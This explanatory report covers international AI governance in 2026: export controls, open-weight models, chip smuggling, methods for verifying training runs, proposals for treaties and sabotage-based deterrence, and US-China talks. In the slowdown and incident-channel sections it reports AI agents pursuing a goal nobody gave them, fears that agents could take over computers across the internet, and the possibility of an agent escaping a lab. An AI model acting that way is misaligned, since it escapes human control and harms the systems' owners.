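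Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. American export rules generally don't apply to published software.

A developer has more control before training begins, when it can leave dangerous material out of the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Attempts to restore the missing knowledge largely failed, even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But a user could still supply the information in a prompt, and a much larger model might work some of it out from harmless biology.

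The last opportunity comes just before release, when a regulator could require tests with the safeguards removed, or some months of selling access first.

After an open model is released, the US government can make American websites stop hosting its files and make cloud companies check their customers. These measures would hinder large operations more than small ones, which might need only one server. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips.

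10¹² parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 gigabytes

### American companies that use Chinese models

According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees found in a report published on November 20, 2026 that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to customise and effective. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

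Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that 20 to 30% of the start-ups he saw used open models, and that about 80% of those probably used Chinese ones. That is roughly a fifth of all the start-ups he saw, though the share may well have changed since.

The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models later. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. The restrictions might protect government systems from hidden faults, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading the models. American alternatives would make American companies less dependent on China, but nobody could recall a dangerous one after its release either.

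Strict rules for closed models could also send more customers to Chinese models, unless legitimate defenders can still use the closed ones. Such rules sent Hugging Face to a Chinese model during the July attack.

### How chip controls work

Since October 2022, exporters have needed an American licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making them. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China.

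One test for a chip is its "total processing performance":

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip under the strictest controls. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, and it scores about 2,400. The H20 is much worse than the H100 for training models, but it is good at running finished ones because running a model depends more on memory.

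The policy has changed repeatedly. In 2025 the government restricted the H20 as well, then relented. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 the government tightened the limits again just before Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

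China is still short of computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14

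A training run that used all of Colossus 2 for a month would therefore take about 14 months at the Huawei site. If better methods cut the necessary computation by two-thirds each year, they would make up that 14-fold difference in about two and a half years.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by months, so comparing single sites must overstate China's disadvantage. American developers don't devote a whole site to one training run, and Chinese developers can use several sites, rent chips abroad, buy smuggled chips, or train their models on the answers of American ones.

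### The evidence of smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody reliably tracks chips after their first sale.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors alleged that the group showed auditors dummy servers, a deception comparable to showing nuclear inspectors dummy fuel.

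Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he said he now believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, but lawmakers signalled that their investigation would continue.

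Even 140,000 chips a year would not let China match American computing power, but they could be enough to train a frontier model. Chip controls can therefore limit a country's total computing power without stopping one well-connected developer from training such a model.

### What the controls slow and what they stop

Chip controls slow the training of very large models. They also limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve and how many agents it can use for AI research. Amodei calls the controls a major contributor to the American lead, though he has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors.

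The controls don't stop developers from training smaller models, using published methods or distilling American models, and they don't affect models that people have already downloaded. They may also become less effective over time, because they give Chinese companies more reason to develop chips that the United States can't block.

The controls therefore mainly give people time to build defences against misuse. They may do more to prevent loss of control, since automated AI research takes a lot of computing power. But a developer short of chips and afraid of losing the race may use fewer of them for safety tests.

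### Could rivals check each other's training?

Frontier training still needs thousands of advanced chips, so two governments could agree to limit the size of training runs. Each would need to know where the other's chips were and what they were computing.

A chip register would record every advanced chip from the factory onwards. A few companies make nearly all such chips, so new ones would be easy to register, but inspectors would struggle to find those already sold. No international register exists.

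Software can help check where a registered chip is. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built an optional system that does this by timing a chip's replies to a distant server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far the chip is from the server.

greatest possible distance = answer time × signal speed ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. Beijing is more than 4,000 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take over 40 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer. The method only works if the chip contains a secret key that nobody can copy. Otherwise, a device in Singapore could answer in its place.

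Satellites can already find the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could then enter them and count the chips, but they couldn't tell by looking at a chip whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

To tell the difference, inspectors would need records from the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that it produced those snapshots. They could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a secret training run used 1% of the registered chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

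1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Sampling would not find a secret run on unregistered chips. To find one, governments would depend on intelligence and on whistleblowers, who could report a hidden site or a false record. Whistleblowers are most useful in countries that protect them, but defectors revealed the size of even the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme.

| Method | What it could reveal | Status in late 2026 |
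|---|---|---|
| **Chip register** | Who owns each chip | Practical for new chips; no international register |
| **Location checks** | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has built an optional version |
| **Satellite images** | Large data centres | In use |
| **On-site inspections** | How many chips a site has | Practical, but no agency has the right to carry them out |
| **Monitoring in or beside chips** | Whether they trained a large model | Mostly research |
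| **Whistleblowers** | Hidden sites and false records | Some national protection; no international scheme |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could eventually combine such methods so that one could catch what another missed. But it found that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. Two governments could start with a register and inspections, and later add monitoring of the chips' work.

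These methods check computation, so the limit would have to fall over time, like any compute threshold. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

### A treaty to halt development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops dangerous AI advances until development can proceed safely. The institute has long argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The agreement they propose would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous AI research, but let people keep using current AI systems that are safe. It relies heavily on verification, because the parties would not trust each other.

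The draft sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. If each H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit.

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years

The limit is strict enough to leave a large margin for better training methods. But 16 chips fit in two servers, which are far easier to hide than a data centre. The research ban would be even harder to check, since a researcher can work out better methods on paper. The parties would also have to decide which existing models were safe enough to keep. That decision is harder after the incidents of July 2026 than it was when the institute wrote the draft in 2025.

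The treaty's great advantage is that it would cover systems that a company or an army built for its own use. An American ban on superintelligence, such as the Sanders bill, could cover those systems only in the United States.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state will stop a rival from reaching overwhelming AI power if it can, because the rival might dominate it or lose control of the AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", and it does not rely on rivals keeping promises.

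A state would first spy on its rival's projects. If one looked threatening, the state could secretly corrupt the training run, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to respond this way. The three recommend making the steps clear in advance and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Their strategy also includes keeping chips and weights from terrorists and making more chips at home.

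This approach needs no treaty, and some of the means already exist. But a state can only respond to a danger it has detected, and METR needed interviews and confidential data to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up. A foreign spy might miss such a change or report one that hadn't happened. Bombing a data centre also wouldn't destroy any copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

Inspectors still can't account for Iran's enriched uranium after the June 2025 attacks on its nuclear sites. The last step, attacking a data centre, might similarly push a rival's work into smaller, hidden sites. It might also start a war between nuclear powers.

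### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to adversaries. These countries would coordinate their safety rules so that companies faced compatible standards, and their police and intelligence agencies would work together against terrorists who used AI. They would also share the economic benefits, help defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs.

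Amodei hopes that these advantages will attract more countries, ideally the whole world. The coalition could begin without China's consent, which makes it the easiest of the three strategies to start. But it would not directly protect against an accident in a country outside it. It also depends on members being able to trust one another, and the June order against Anthropic cut off American allies along with everyone else.

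By September, Amodei had added coordination with authoritarian governments to the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks democratic governments to attempt this coordination as far as possible and to take the difficulty of verification seriously. In November, he still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

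He wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety but keep the chip controls. These aims are in some tension, because a government that is behind has less reason to accept a limit that would preserve its rival's lead. But the controls also give the United States something to offer in return for inspections.

### The calls for a slowdown

In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked Washington to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. They included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. On September 12, the companies went further. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace for their models, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

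Amodei gave two reasons in his essay that month. AI's growing ability to build better AI had greatly sped up progress since the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess about future models, and his company sells AI models, but the attack and the faster progress are well documented.

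Amodei asked developers to give outside evaluators the same daily access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He said they would need government help with some of this, since competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

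Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival states by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Getting rivals to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

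Anthropic has since begun to slow some of its own work. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### The United Nations and China

On September 23 Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council. Both asked governments to set safeguards, and Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei called for common testing standards and ways to verify what models can do. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make controlling AI a central subject when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

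*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Trump said the United States would reject efforts to control AI. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or set up a new global authority.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. As ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports, he warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and urged countries to promote open-source models. His criticism would apply to a coalition like Amodei's. China also benefits from open models, because they attract foreign users it might not win with closed ones. But open models make any agreement against misuse harder to keep.

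Direct talks have gone somewhat better. After Xi visited Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). By mid-November they still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

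Xi proposed cooperation on AI before he and Trump met again in Shenzhen (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). On November 19 they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance reports that they also discussed superintelligence, without defining the term. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

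None of these announcements included a limit on training or a way to check compliance. An incident channel could still help if an agent escaped from one country's laboratory into another's networks. Officials could use it to find out quickly whether they were dealing with an accident or an attack.

### What can one country achieve alone?

An American law would cover the developers that usually reach a dangerous ability first. It could require them to find the danger, warn defenders and guard the model's weights before an open-weight model caught up. It could also prevent a loss of control at those companies. That would be worthwhile even if foreign developers took the same risks, because the danger is greater when all developers are careless than when only the foreign ones are.

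But delay would shrink the American lead. If each new model had to wait 70 days before being used to help build the next, and this delayed the next model by as long, three such waits would use up a seven-month lead over a rival that didn't wait. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American companies could do other work in the meantime, and foreign developers that learn from American models would slow down too. Bessent's objection that China won't pause is therefore stronger against a long halt than against tests, security and incident reports, which take much less time.

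One country's law can't stop a foreign developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. China's government could stop Chinese developers, since it already requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public. It also has a reason to, because a pathogen made with a Chinese model could spread in China.

An agreement between rival governments to withhold the weights of any model that fails a test for biological dangers would be narrower than a limit on training and much easier to check. Anyone can download published weights, so each government could test the models released in the other's country. It would discover a violation at once, but by then the model would be out of anyone's control.
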